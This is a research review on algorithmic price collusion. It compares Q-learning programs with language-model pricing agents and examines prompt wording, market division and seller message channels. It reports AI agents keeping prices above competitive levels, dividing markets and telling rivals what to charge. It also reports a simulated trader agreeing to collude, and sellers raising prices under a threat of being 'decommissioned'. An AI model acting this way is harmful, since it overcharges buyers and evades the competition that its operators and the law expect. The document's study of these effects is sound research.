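An ordinary Q-learning program learns only about the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also let their programs learn what every other price would have earned against the rival's price in that round. At the monopoly price, such a program would immediately learn that a price of 1.66 would have earned 41.17 instead of 33.75. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that this change brought prices down to the competitive level. Without it, prices were high because the programs had not learned that a lower price would earn more.

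This result has two limits. A real seller must know how buyers respond to prices to calculate what other prices would have earned. The programs also optimized only for the current round, so they had no incentive to enforce a high price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of exploration. The programs of Asker and colleagues explored mechanically, because their starting estimates were too high and they tried another price whenever one earned less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues called the resulting high prices spurious, because the sellers had failed to find a profitable price cut. They maintained that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, in which punishment makes a cut unprofitable. As evidence, they cited the effect of the discount factor and the response to a forced price cut.

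### Does the price war punish anything?

Epivent and Lambin found that a similar price war follows when a seller is forced to raise its price. Human cartels are not known to punish a member for charging more, so this finding makes it less natural to interpret the price wars as punishment. It doesn't rule that interpretation out, because a rule that starts a price war after every departure could still deter cuts. Den Boer and colleagues showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of a cut, a response and a recovery in a version with only two prices.

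Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the most thorough check so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million rounds each in the original market, then switched off learning and exploration. The pairs had an average price index of 0.67. A frozen program is a list of 225 responses, so they could also calculate exactly the most profitable plan against it.

| Test on the frozen programs | Result |
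|---|---|
| One seller cuts its price for a round | The rival cuts too in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and the first cut loses money in 946 |
| One seller raises its price to the monopoly level for a round | The rival cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| One seller follows the best possible plan against its partner | Its profit rises by 17.5 percent on average |
| The opponent plays grim trigger, starting from a high price | 77 percent of programs undercut it within four rounds |
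| Each program meets a partner from another training run | The price index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 |

The first result replicates the original finding. On the scale of 100 buyers, the price cut gained the seller an average of 3.5 in the first round and lost it 20.8 in later rounds. But in the test, the seller has to return to its old strategy after the cut, so it takes part in the price war that follows. A seller that planned for its partner's reaction could do better by departing from its old strategy for longer. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were following the best plan, and both programs did so in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the profitable deviations.

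They also rely on how easily prices recover. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting situations led back to the same prices, so prices would recover after any disturbance. This is weak evidence against punishment, because a rule that punishes every cut could produce the same result. If both sellers charged the Nash price for one round after any departure and then returned to the monopoly price, prices would also recover from every starting point. Recovery is weak evidence for punishment too, since pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their old prices in 70 percent of trials.

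The profitable plans are the stronger objection, but they are hard to reconcile with the original paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each program played a best response to the other, at least in the situations that arose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this check considered only a single departure followed by a return to the old strategy, but the original paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy. Training also differed between the two studies, though when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to settle the question, and a larger rerun would take little compute.

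### Programs that have to grow up together

The fall in prices after rematching matters more in practice than the argument over punishment. Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could avoid the long learning period by training their programs offline. But programs trained in separate runs lose about 80 percent of their price increase when they compete with each other. They can recover some of it by continuing to learn, but this takes tens of thousands more rounds at real prices.

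Den Boer and colleagues also object to the time scale. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 100 rounds make up only 0.6 percent of the total the program is supposed to maximise, so profits that arrive after 400,000 rounds are worthless by that standard. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. It argues that this much synchronisation would probably require an explicit cartel agreement.

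Firms that use language models don't need to synchronise anything. If two shops buy the same popular model, they already have the matching set-up that firms using Q-learning would need to arrange. The patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study needed only about 195 rounds, with no earlier practice in that market.

### How other learning programs price

Bichler and colleagues tested seven pricing algorithms other than Q-learning in a market where the cheapest seller wins every buyer. Three were bandit learners, which learn only from the profit earned at the price they charged. Three were full-information learners, which use the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The seventh was PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method designed to maximize long-run reward. Each algorithm played against itself and against each of the other six for ten million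 rounds, with ten runs per pairing.

Most pairings ended with prices close to cost, including 20 of the 21 that didn't involve a bandit learner called UCB. UCB scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and charges the price with the highest score. Two UCB sellers kept prices at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the price ceiling). One plausible reason is that UCB doesn't explore at random, so two copies can test the same prices at the same time and never find out what undercutting would earn.

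Pairs of full-information learners reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while bandit learners needed between 100,000 and ten million. So the standard learners mostly end up competing, but some could charge high prices for a long time first.

PPO, like Q-learning, optimizes for long-run profit, yet it reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings. A long-run goal is therefore not enough to produce high prices. The raw-history language models, by contrast, kept prices high in the same market.

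### Language models against slower learners

A firm has little reason to pay for a language model unless it earns more than the software already in use. Bichler and colleagues therefore tested their summary agent, which updated every 25 rounds, against Exp3, PPO, UCB and another bandit learner. The agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, with ten runs against each opponent.

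The language model profited by undercutting the Q-learning algorithms. Towards the end of the runs, they were still experimenting with prices well above cost, and the language model charged less than they did in 57 to 60 percent of rounds. It benefited from its rival's slow learning and did not need the rival to cooperate. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the gap between cost and their maximum price, compared with 95 percent when two summary agents competed.

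This advantage doesn't seem to require much reasoning. The researchers wrote a short algorithm that keeps most of its previous price distribution, favours prices that recently earned well and rarely tries higher ones. The algorithm reproduced the summary agent's final prices with an average error of 0.02 in a market where prices run from 0.10 to 0.36. A firm could probably get most of the benefit from a program like this at almost no cost per decision.

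The advantage also depends on the opponent. The raw-history agent took 63 percent of the profit in a single run against Exp3, but only 29 percent against coin betting, a full-information learner. Coin betting stayed one or two price steps below the language model's high price for about 200 rounds, until the language model stopped charging that price and prices fell.

These results suggest one way high prices might spread, though the evidence is incomplete. Firms would replace slow learners with language models because the language models earn more, and prices would rise once every seller had switched. The best evidence of extra profit is for the summary agent, but two summary agents compete prices down to near cost. The raw-history agent keeps prices high against a copy of itself, but the evidence that it beats standard learners is much weaker.

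### A language model paired with a Q-learner

Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner in the logit duopoly. They trained two Q-learners against each other until their strategies stopped changing, then matched one of them with a patient agent running the 32B DeepSeek model. They froze the Q-learner in one condition and let it keep learning in the other. Each condition had ten runs of 1,000 rounds, and none of the runs settled.

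| Pair | Price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 1.80 | 22% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% |

For the runs with a Q-learner, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in round 1,000, so it understates the market average. Even so, the gap from 22 percent is large. Keppo and colleagues say it arises because the Q-learner can't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. In its notes, the language model wrote about holding its price at 1.59 to encourage stability, but it then lowered the price to 1.51 because the Q-learner kept charging less.

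Frozen Q-learners also price near the competitive level when they are rematched with Q-learners from another training run, which suggests that the language model may have little to do with the low prices. The frozen program had lost the partner it trained with, and any new partner might have had the same effect.

The Q-learner may also have been poorly trained. At the exploration rate that Keppo and colleagues give, a program makes only about 250 random choices before it almost stops exploring, compared with about 250,000 in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. The pairings are therefore decent evidence that a mismatched competitor can keep prices down, but little evidence of how a language model would fare against a well-trained Q-learner that had time to adapt to it.

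### Which route is likelier

| | Q-learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach high prices | 400,000 to several million rounds | About 200 to 300 rounds in the same market |
| Exploitability | The best plan against a frozen program gains 17.5 percent on average | A full-information learner took 71 percent of the profit in one run |
| Cost per decision | Looking up a number in a table | One call to a model, unless one call covers many rounds |
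| Sensitivity to wording | None, but settings such as the number of prices matter | Large |
| Legibility | Every response is visible, but without reasons | Written reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| Evidence of punishment | Rivals answer cuts, but longer deviations pay | Strongest for GPT-5.2, and only in some runs |

For a shop that changes its prices daily or hourly, the difference in speed matters most. A language model could reach a high price within a year of daily decisions, but a Q-learning program would still be learning after the products, the competitors and probably the shop itself had changed.

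Prompt wording doesn't affect Q-learning algorithms, but their results depend heavily on technical choices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the algorithms 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same training time, the average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Real sellers can usually choose among far more than 15 prices.

A Q-learning program is easier to audit than a language model. An inspector with a copy of the program's Q-table can work out its response to every possible pair of prices and calculate whether any deviation would be profitable. A language model's next price can depend on its notes, which could contain almost any text, so an inspector can test only a sample of situations.

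Q-learning has the advantage in markets where prices change very fast. At ten decisions a second, 850,000 rounds take about a day. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the language model took about a minute and a half per decision. Faster models would narrow that gap, but in such markets a firm would more likely use a language model to adjust a simpler pricing program occasionally than to set every price.

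## How instructions about profit, time horizon and role change prices

Merchants tell a language-model pricing agent in words what goal to pursue and how much weight to give future profit, whereas in a Q-learning program that weight is a number in the code. The wording can change prices substantially. With one model, raising the stated discount factor from 0 to 0.95 raised the average price from just above cost to well above the monopoly price. Economic theory predicts the direction of that change but not its size. A milder request for early profit had no visible effect on another model. There is little evidence on how assigned roles, such as a cautious manager or an aggressive trader, affect prices.

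### A preference for early profit

Impatient sellers should find it harder to collude, so a merchant might lower prices by asking its pricing agent for quick profits. Human subjects in laboratory duopolies have behaved roughly as this predicts, colluding less when future profits were discounted more heavily. At Harrington's suggestion, Fish and colleagues tested this instruction on GPT-4 in March and April 2025.

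P3 is a new prefix made by rewriting the goal in P2. P2 encourages exploration and mentions that undercutting sells more, and its goal is profit "in the long run". P3's goal also spans many rounds, but it adds that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Both sellers used P3 in 12 runs of 300 rounds.

Prices hardly changed. The average over the last 50 rounds was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under P2, and the median was 1.680, compared with 1.663. Average profit was 28.25 a round, compared with 28.62. With only twelve runs, a small effect could easily go undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

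The agents' notes changed more than their prices did. Under P3, the notes contained 94 sentences about price wars, about eight per run, compared with fewer than five per run under P2. All but three leaned towards avoiding a price war. By the paper's count, a P3 plan was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 plan to discuss price wars and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it more, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it more.

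P3 agents wrote about price wars at least as often as P1 agents did, yet they priced like P2 agents. This may be because the number of times agents mention price wars is a poor guide to what they charge. That explanation is simpler than one in which the preference for early profit pushed prices down and extra worry about price wars pushed them back up, since it would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel so exactly. The result weakens the argument that P1 prices were high because P1 agents worried more, but it does not affect the evidence from the implantation trials.

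It is also doubtful that theory predicts a fall in prices here. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.99 prefers a given profit sooner rather than later, yet in this market a discount factor of 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price. An agent could therefore follow P3 exactly and still charge the monopoly price, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored its instructions.

### A discount factor stated as a number

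Keppo and colleagues gave more explicit instructions. They told the agent to maximize discounted profits and gave it the unit cost and a discount factor. In the single-seller version of the prompt, the discount factor appears only as "Discount factor (delta)" followed by 0.95.

| Instruction to both sellers | Model | Runs | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit (P2) | GPT-4 | 21 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
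| Sooner profit preferred (P3) | GPT-4 | 12 | 1.69 | 0.47 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | DeepSeek 32B | 10 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Discount factor 0 | DeepSeek 32B | 10 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
| Discount factor 0 | GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1.05 | −0.94 |

As theory predicts, the DeepSeek model's patient sellers charged well above the Nash price, while its myopic sellers settled at that price after about 159 rounds, with very little variation between runs. The patient agents also mentioned the discount factor in their reasoning. One wrote in round 16 that a discount factor of 0.95 "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war".

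GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction, but its patient sellers charged more than a monopolist would, and its myopic sellers priced 29 percent below the Nash price. At that level, each myopic seller earned about 2.3 a round instead of the competitive 22.3.

Myopia doesn't explain such a low price, because a seller that cared only about the current round would have raised it. By the logit formula, the most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.05 is about 1.33, which would earn 7.9 in that round. GPT-5-mini sellers charged almost exactly the same price when the researchers told them not to collude, so the model may have treated a discount factor of 0 as an instruction to compete as hard as possible.

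Keppo and colleagues write that outcomes rise steadily with the stated discount factor, but they report results only for 0 and 0.95, and two points can't show the shape of the relationship. Values in between would be a better test of whether agents reason as the theory does. With the grim trigger, two sellers can sustain a price of 1.70 once the discount factor reaches about 0.18, 1.80 at about 0.26 and the monopoly price at 0.39. More patience than that would also let them sustain some prices above the monopoly level, but both would earn less there, so they would have no reason to aim for them. If agents charged much more at 0.95 than at 0.50, they would probably be taking the number as a loose hint about how cooperative to be. (Theory doesn't rule this out entirely, since it leaves open which of the sustainable prices the sellers will choose.)

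Some models barely respond to a stated horizon. When Tran and Yu told small open models that future profit didn't count, Mistral-7B's price index fell from 0.75 to 0.69, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.86 to 2.16. Neither model had been punishing price cuts, so the instruction had no forward-looking strategy to remove. GPT-5.2, however, stopped matching its rival's cuts in full when given the same instruction. A stated horizon seems to matter only if the model can connect it to its pricing.

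### Why the two instructions may act differently

The two instructions differ most obviously in strength. P3 contains a preference of unknown size and keeps profit over many periods as the goal, whereas a discount factor of 0 gives future profit no weight. The wording may also matter. "Discount factor" is a standard term in the theory of repeated games, and a model trained on economics texts has probably seen it next to discussions of when collusion holds, an association that "sooner is better than later" lacks.

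These explanations are untested, because the two experiments also used different models and prompts. GPT-4 predates the reasoning models that Keppo and colleagues used, and might also have ignored a discount factor of 0. Giving one model each instruction in separate runs, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would be an easy way to settle much of this.

Experiments with other games also suggest that precise instructions have more predictable effects. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a game of sharing network resources and a Cournot game. Most models complied when the prompt told them to play the best response to a given payoff formula. With looser instructions, behaviour depended on the prompt, the context and the model, and fairness was central to the models' reasoning. A fairness motive could keep prices up even when sellers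 don't expect retaliation, because a seller that aims for fair shares may avoid taking its rival's customers.

Yao and colleagues point out, however, that a precise instruction to play the best response makes most of the strategic decisions for the agent, which removes much of the reason for using a language model. A merchant would also have to supply the demand formula, and a merchant who knew it could calculate the price with a few lines of ordinary code.

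An instruction such as "maximize profit" leaves the agent to decide how far ahead to look, how much to experiment and how to treat a rival. Incidental phrases can then change these decisions. Garra interprets the price gap between P1 and P2 as the result of such phrases changing the agent's strategic frame.

### Letting a language model rewrite the instructions

So far, researchers have written the prompts by hand. Firms increasingly let a language model revise an agent's prompt based on the agent's results, which could produce wordings that no merchant would think of. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested whether this process makes sellers collude.

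Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets with logit-type demand, each lasting 30 rounds. Buyers' sensitivity to price drifted slowly, so the agents had to keep adjusting. Each agent had a fixed prompt, which told it to maximize profit and explore thoroughly, and a block of strategic advice that started empty. After all four markets had run, another language model read each seller's records from each market in turn and revised the advice after each one. Tian ran this cycle three times, for 24 revisions in all. The rules barred the model revising the advice from naming specific prices or using the advice as a secret channel between sellers.

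Total profit did not change significantly in any round of optimized advice. The sellers were already pricing above the Nash level without advice, but the advice made prices steadier and divided the profit more evenly. Tian measured this by how far each seller's profit was from what that seller would earn at the monopoly prices. That distance was smaller after the third round than at the start (p = 0.03).

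The average distance from monopoly profit can shrink while total profit stays the same. In the logit duopoly, each seller earns 33.75 at the monopoly price. If one seller undercuts the other and they earn 41.17 and 20.08, their profits differ from that figure by 10.5 on average. If they split the same total evenly, each earns 30.6, a difference of only 3.1. Tian reasonably describes the change as better coordination, but buyers may have paid about as much before the optimization as after it. The statistical evidence is also modest, because the experiment had only four training markets and the p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of three rounds with the start.

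Tian then tested the optimized advice in four new markets with different demand, and prices were again steady and above the competitive level. The advice therefore contained more than answers specific to the training markets, though the new markets were of the same general type and both sellers still ran the same model with the same text.

The main reason for caution is that both sellers shared this advice. The optimizer revised it to raise their aggregate profit, so advice that helped one seller only at the other's expense would have done little for that aim. This is like two competitors hiring the same consultant and paying for their combined results. A merchant who optimized a prompt for its own profit, against a rival doing the same, might end up with advice to undercut. Nobody has yet tested this with pricing agents in a comparable design, although it would be closer to what independent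 firms do.

The final version of the advice is for the seller to think about its price relative to its rival's, keep a steady discount, avoid ties and stop experimenting sooner. Tian argues that this amounts to tacit coordination, because steady relative discounts let both prices rise together. But a reader who didn't know where the text came from would probably take it for ordinary sales advice, some of it competitive. It is unclear whether the advice sustains high prices, because Tian didn't force either seller to cut its price and measure the response.

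### Roles and attitudes to risk

A merchant might also give the agent a persona, but there is little evidence about how this affects prices. The closest match is an early price-competition simulation in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023). It compared an "active" persona, which encouraged the agent to explore prices actively, with an "aggressive" persona, which encouraged it to adjust prices aggressively, and a version with no persona. The two personas differ by little more than a verb and an adverb, so they vary the style of price changes more than the seller's role. Results from 2023 models are also a poor guide to current models.

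Researchers have tested a wider range of personas in bargaining. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models seven personas, including cooperative, selfish, cunning and desperate, and had them haggle as buyer and seller over a single item. A persona could affect who gets the better deal. But the game has only one seller, so it can't show whether two "cooperative" sellers would keep prices high together.

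The evidence on instructions about risk is clearer, though most of it comes from auctions. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had models choose a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. A higher reserve can bring in more money but makes the item less likely to sell. Telling the models to seek risk raised their reserve prices, but telling them to avoid risk left the prices close to where they were with no instruction. The paper attributes this to the models being cautious by default. If pricing agents are too, they might respond strongly to an instruction to be bold and not at all to an instruction to be careful.

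Instructions to be bold or careful can also change a model's behaviour when they shouldn't. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best choice is to bid what the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid, so their attitude to risk is irrelevant. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested several models in such auctions with different risk instructions.

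| Instruction | Average bid relative to the item's value |
|---|---|
| None | −2.67 |
| Risk-neutral | −1.82 |
| Risk-averse | −4.71 |
| Risk-seeking (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | +8.40 |

Risk-averse wording made the models underbid more, and risk-seeking wording made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid heavily but affected the other models less. The models seem to have acted out the attitude without calculating whether it should change their bids. GPT-5-mini's below-competitive pricing at a discount factor of 0 looks like a similar mistake. In both cases, the instruction moved behaviour in the direction its wording suggests, but further than the agent's goal justified.

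Who is speaking also matters. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied a simulated trader invited to collude by a counterpart at UBS. It compares the wording of an employer's instructions with the wording of an outsider's message, though not in a pricing game. In the chat-only version, the agent agreed 20 percent of the time when UBS's message was neutral, 80 percent when it was framed in terms of losses, and 69 percent when it was framed in terms of blame. Framing in terms of gains made little difference. Each version had ten simulated careers.

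When only the employer's memo carried the framing, agreement ranged from 9 percent with neutral wording to 20 percent with loss wording, and none of the differences was statistically clear. This part had only five careers per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But adding the framing to the memo when UBS's text already carried it also made almost no difference. Agreement was then 81 percent with loss wording and 67 percent with blame wording. At least in this setting, the employer's memo had less influence than UBS's text.

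### What a merchant can and cannot foresee

A merchant who gives a capable model an extreme, explicit time horizon can expect prices to move in the direction theory predicts, but how far they will move is much harder to predict. A merchant using GPT-5-mini who set the discount factor to 0 to make sure of competing fairly could end up selling almost at cost, and one who wrote P3 for the same reason might see no change.

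The effect also depends on the rival's prompt, which the merchant never sees. Two GPT-5-mini sellers with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.05, but when one of them faced a patient rival, the pair averaged 2.00. The same instruction in the merchant's prompt was therefore associated with a very low price in one market and a price above the monopoly level in the other. With the DeepSeek model, the prices were 1.47 and 1.62, so the merchant would face much less uncertainty, but would have to know that about the model in advance.

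Prices also depend on the rival's program and on the rest of the merchant's software, such as whether it shows the agent a full price history or a summary. Bichler and colleagues had language models compete against simple rules that undercut the rival for short-term gain. The models quickly began to avoid prices near cost by setting a high price, which the rule then followed. A merchant who asked only for profit could therefore end up leading prices upwards, even against a rival that used a simple undercutting rule.

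Merchants could find out some of this by running their prompt with small changes in wording, against several kinds of rival, and seeing whether prices shift. In a simulated market, they would also know the Nash price and could tell whether the agent was charging more. They usually wouldn't know the Nash price in their own market, because they don't know exactly how buyers respond to prices. An agent that charged 1.69 when the competitive price was 1.47 would therefore look to them as if it was performing well.

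## Market division and price agreements through messages

In the experiments described so far, each seller had one product and could communicate with its rival only through prices. Sellers with several products can also avoid competing by each keeping to a different one, which is called market division. Sellers that can message each other can agree on a price. Language-model agents have done both without instructions to collude. But some divided markets were good for buyers, and in an experiment on messaging, a threat from the chief executive raised prices about twice as much as the message channel did.

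### Two firms and two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms compete in quantities in the markets for two products, A and B. Both firms ran the same model. In each round, a firm decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. If the firms together made Q units of a product, its price was

$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

In the main setting, firm 1 could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. A run lasted 50 rounds, though the agents didn't know this. They saw up to 15 rounds of market data, kept plans and insights as GPT-4 did in the logit duopoly, and had no way to communicate.

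A firm maximizes its profit on a product when the number of units it makes equals 100 minus its unit cost minus half its rival's quantity. The best quantity is therefore 60 minus half the rival's quantity for the lower-cost producer, and 50 minus half the rival's quantity for the higher-cost producer. Both firms make their best quantity when the lower-cost producer makes 46.7 units and the higher-cost producer makes 26.7, which is the Nash equilibrium shown in the first row below. The other rows show the results if each firm makes only the product for which it is the lower-cost producer.

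| What the firms do | Units of cheap product, per firm | Units of dear product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1.00 |
| Specialise, with total output unchanged | 73.3 | 0 | 63.33 | 1,711 | 1.00 |
| Specialise and cut output to the monopoly level | 60 | 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 0.67 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. The ratio divides it by its level under competition, so a figure below 1 means buyers are worse off.

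Full specialisation at the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 25 percent. Three quarters of that gain comes from moving production to the lower-cost firm, which doesn't hurt buyers, and the rest comes from making less and charging more. Market division alone therefore doesn't show harm, and Lin and colleagues measured both division and consumer surplus. They measured division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly, and it is 0.54 in the competitive equilibrium.

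### How often the market divides

In the run that Lin and colleagues present as textbook collusion, two GPT-4.1 firms reached an index of 1.0 in both markets and a consumer surplus ratio of about 0.73. That ratio corresponds to roughly 62 units of each product, close to the monopoly quantity of 60.

The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many divided the markets, but only a few also held output down at buyers' expense. They ran GPT-4.1 the most, five times at each of three settings for the randomness of its answers, with both unequal and equal costs. In its runs, market concentration and consumer surplus differed from competitive levels by statistically significant amounts.

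*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives two counts of how often markets divide. The first is from Lin and colleagues' earlier runs with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, in which markets divided in all 10 runs with unequal costs. However, the firms in those runs often produced too much, frequently settling at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, an almost complete division. By the demand formula, 85 units of a product sell at 57.50, which is below the competitive price. Consumer surplus would be a third higher than under competition and each firm would earn about 1,438, slightly less than under competition, so the division would benefit only the buyers.

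The second count comes from their own replication, run mainly to test governance rules. It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. Without governance rules, 50 percent of 90 runs showed severe collusion. But their scale measures only how specialised the firms are and how concentrated the markets are. With costs of 40 and 50, a firm counts as severely collusive once it makes more than about 5.3 times as much of one product as of the other. The 80-and-5 pattern would easily qualify. The replication is good evidence that newer models still divide markets, but the 50 percent figure doesn't measure how often buyers paid too much.

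### Whether lower costs explain the division

Firms with different costs would specialise to some extent even if they competed, but in this market the cost differences alone would not make them specialise completely. Under competition, the higher-cost producer of each product would still supply 36 percent of it. With its rival's cost at 40, it would stop making the product only if its own cost were 70 or more.

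A firm that stays out therefore gives up profit in the current round. Suppose firm 2 is the only seller of product B and makes 60 units. Firm 1 could make 20 units of B, which would lower the price from 70 to 60. Firm 1 would earn an extra 200, and firm 2 would lose 600. If firm 2 responded by competing in both markets forever, entry would be a mistake for any firm with a discount factor above 0.36.

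The strongest evidence against the cost explanation is a run in which the two costs were 49 and 50. Competitive firms would split each market 51 percent to 49. By staying out of its rival's market, each firm gives up about 300 a round, or 23 percent of its profit from the divided market, yet the GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets. This was a single run, and the agents could still have used the cost difference of 1 to choose which product to take. They could not do this when costs were equal, and GPT-4.1's results with equal costs also differed significantly from competition.

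Besides costs, the prompt is another possible innocent explanation. It told every agent that producing very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified if it raises profit, especially when unit costs are high, which is close to recommending specialisation. Overproduction could also have led agents to specialise. One GPT-4.1 agent wrote that leaving the market for B was advisable when supply kept the price below cost. If a rival floods a market with 80 units, a firm whose cost is 50 can earn at most 50 a round there, so it gives up very little by leaving. It would need a different reason to stay out after the rival had cut back to 60 units.

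Lin and colleagues think fear of retaliation kept agents out of markets they had left. They write that agents never re-entered these markets, although doing so would have been profitable in the short term. Some of the agents' notes support this explanation, such as a GPT-4.1 agent's reminder to watch for re-entry or sudden retaliation by its competitor. But the appendix also quotes a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that, like an ordinary competitor, was considering returning to a market it had left because its rival had reduced output there.

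A forced-deviation test would help here too. The experimenter could make one firm put 20 units into its rival's market for a round, then check whether the rival retaliates in either market. Until someone runs this test, tacit collusion is a plausible explanation for runs where firms had similar costs and restricted output, but a weak one for runs where they overproduced. None of these runs involved explicit collusion, because the firms never communicated.

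### Letting sellers write to each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of the effect of messages. In a continuous double auction, the format stock exchanges use, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. The simulated auction had five sellers, whose cost was 80 per lot of metal, and five buyers, who valued each lot at 100. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, at the midpoint between the matched bid and ask.

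In the standard version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round. The prompt didn't suggest what to write about. GPT-4.1 agents played 10 sessions with messaging and 10 without it. A third set of sessions, discussed below, added a threat from the chief executive.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit of the sellers | Lots sold, out of 150 (estimate) |
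|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and a threat from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |

*The last column divides total profit by the average profit per lot. It is rough, because the average price gives every round equal weight.*

The channel raised the average trade price by 2.81, or about 3 percent. This increase is uncertain because there were so few sessions and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (86.18 to 89.69 without messages, 88.06 to 92.87 with them). The difference was clearer in the sellers' asks, which on average stayed above 90 and became more alike over time with messages, but were no longer above 90 after the first 10 rounds without them. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, also identified significantly more attempts to coordinate in the sellers' private reasoning when the channel was open.

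Sellers with the channel charged more but earned less, because buyers often refused to pay. Agrawal and colleagues also found, in several of their experiments, that sellers that colluded more made less money. Buyers did even worse, with their total gain falling from about 980 to about 410 by the same rough estimate, mostly because fewer trades took place.

Agrawal and colleagues use 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But any price from 80 to 100 balances supply and demand in this market, since sellers offer five lots and buyers want five at every price in that range. A price of 92 could therefore result from each seller bargaining hard on its own. With as many buyers as sellers, a seller only has to satisfy one buyer to make a sale and doesn't have to undercut other sellers. The channel seems to have helped sellers hold out together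 against buyers, which is a little different from preventing a price war.

The agents also knew which round was the last, so by backward induction, rational sellers couldn't have kept prices up by threatening each other. The GPT-4.1 sellers evidently either didn't reason this way or didn't act on it.

These sessions contain explicit collusion in the sense that sellers told each other what to charge, but it is less clear whether the collusion worked. Agrawal and colleagues' definition requires both coordination and a price above the competitive level, and the average trade price of 90.52 can't be distinguished from the competitive price of 90.

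### Which models are selling, and which are buying

With the channel open, Agrawal and colleagues also compared three groups of sellers. Five GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of 91.44, five Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at 88.63, and a mixed group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers at 89.37. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a deal. The mixed group earned the most, 638, compared with 603 for the GPT-4.1 group and 536 for the Claude group, although the intervals for all three overlap widely.

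The buyers in this comparison were a mixture of both models, whereas in the messaging experiment they were all GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 sellers with a message channel earned 603 against the mixed buyers and 451 against the GPT-4.1 buyers. That difference is almost as large as the difference between sellers with and without messages. Most pricing experiments replace buyers with a demand formula, so they can't show how the buyers' models affect sellers' earnings.

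### A threat from the chief executive

For the sessions with pressure, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the company's chief executive to each seller's prompt. It said that management was tracking the average price of the seller's trades and that a seller that did not maintain healthy margins would be "decommissioned". The pressure raised the average trade price by 5.74, from 90.52 to 96.26, with a narrow interval of 95.84 to 96.60. This increase was about twice as large as the channel's, and this time the effect is clear.

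Agrawal and colleagues describe these sellers as colluding sooner and at a higher level, and the coordination scores were very high from the start. But the sellers also had a reason to charge more regardless of what the others did. The message described a score based on price per trade, under which a single sale at 97 rates higher than ten sales at 90. Sellers that took this literally would refuse low bids even if they had no rivals. Since all five had the same message, their asks would also be similar without any coordination. The asks could even have stayed close to their starting values, because the experimenters opened each session with random asks between 95 and 100.

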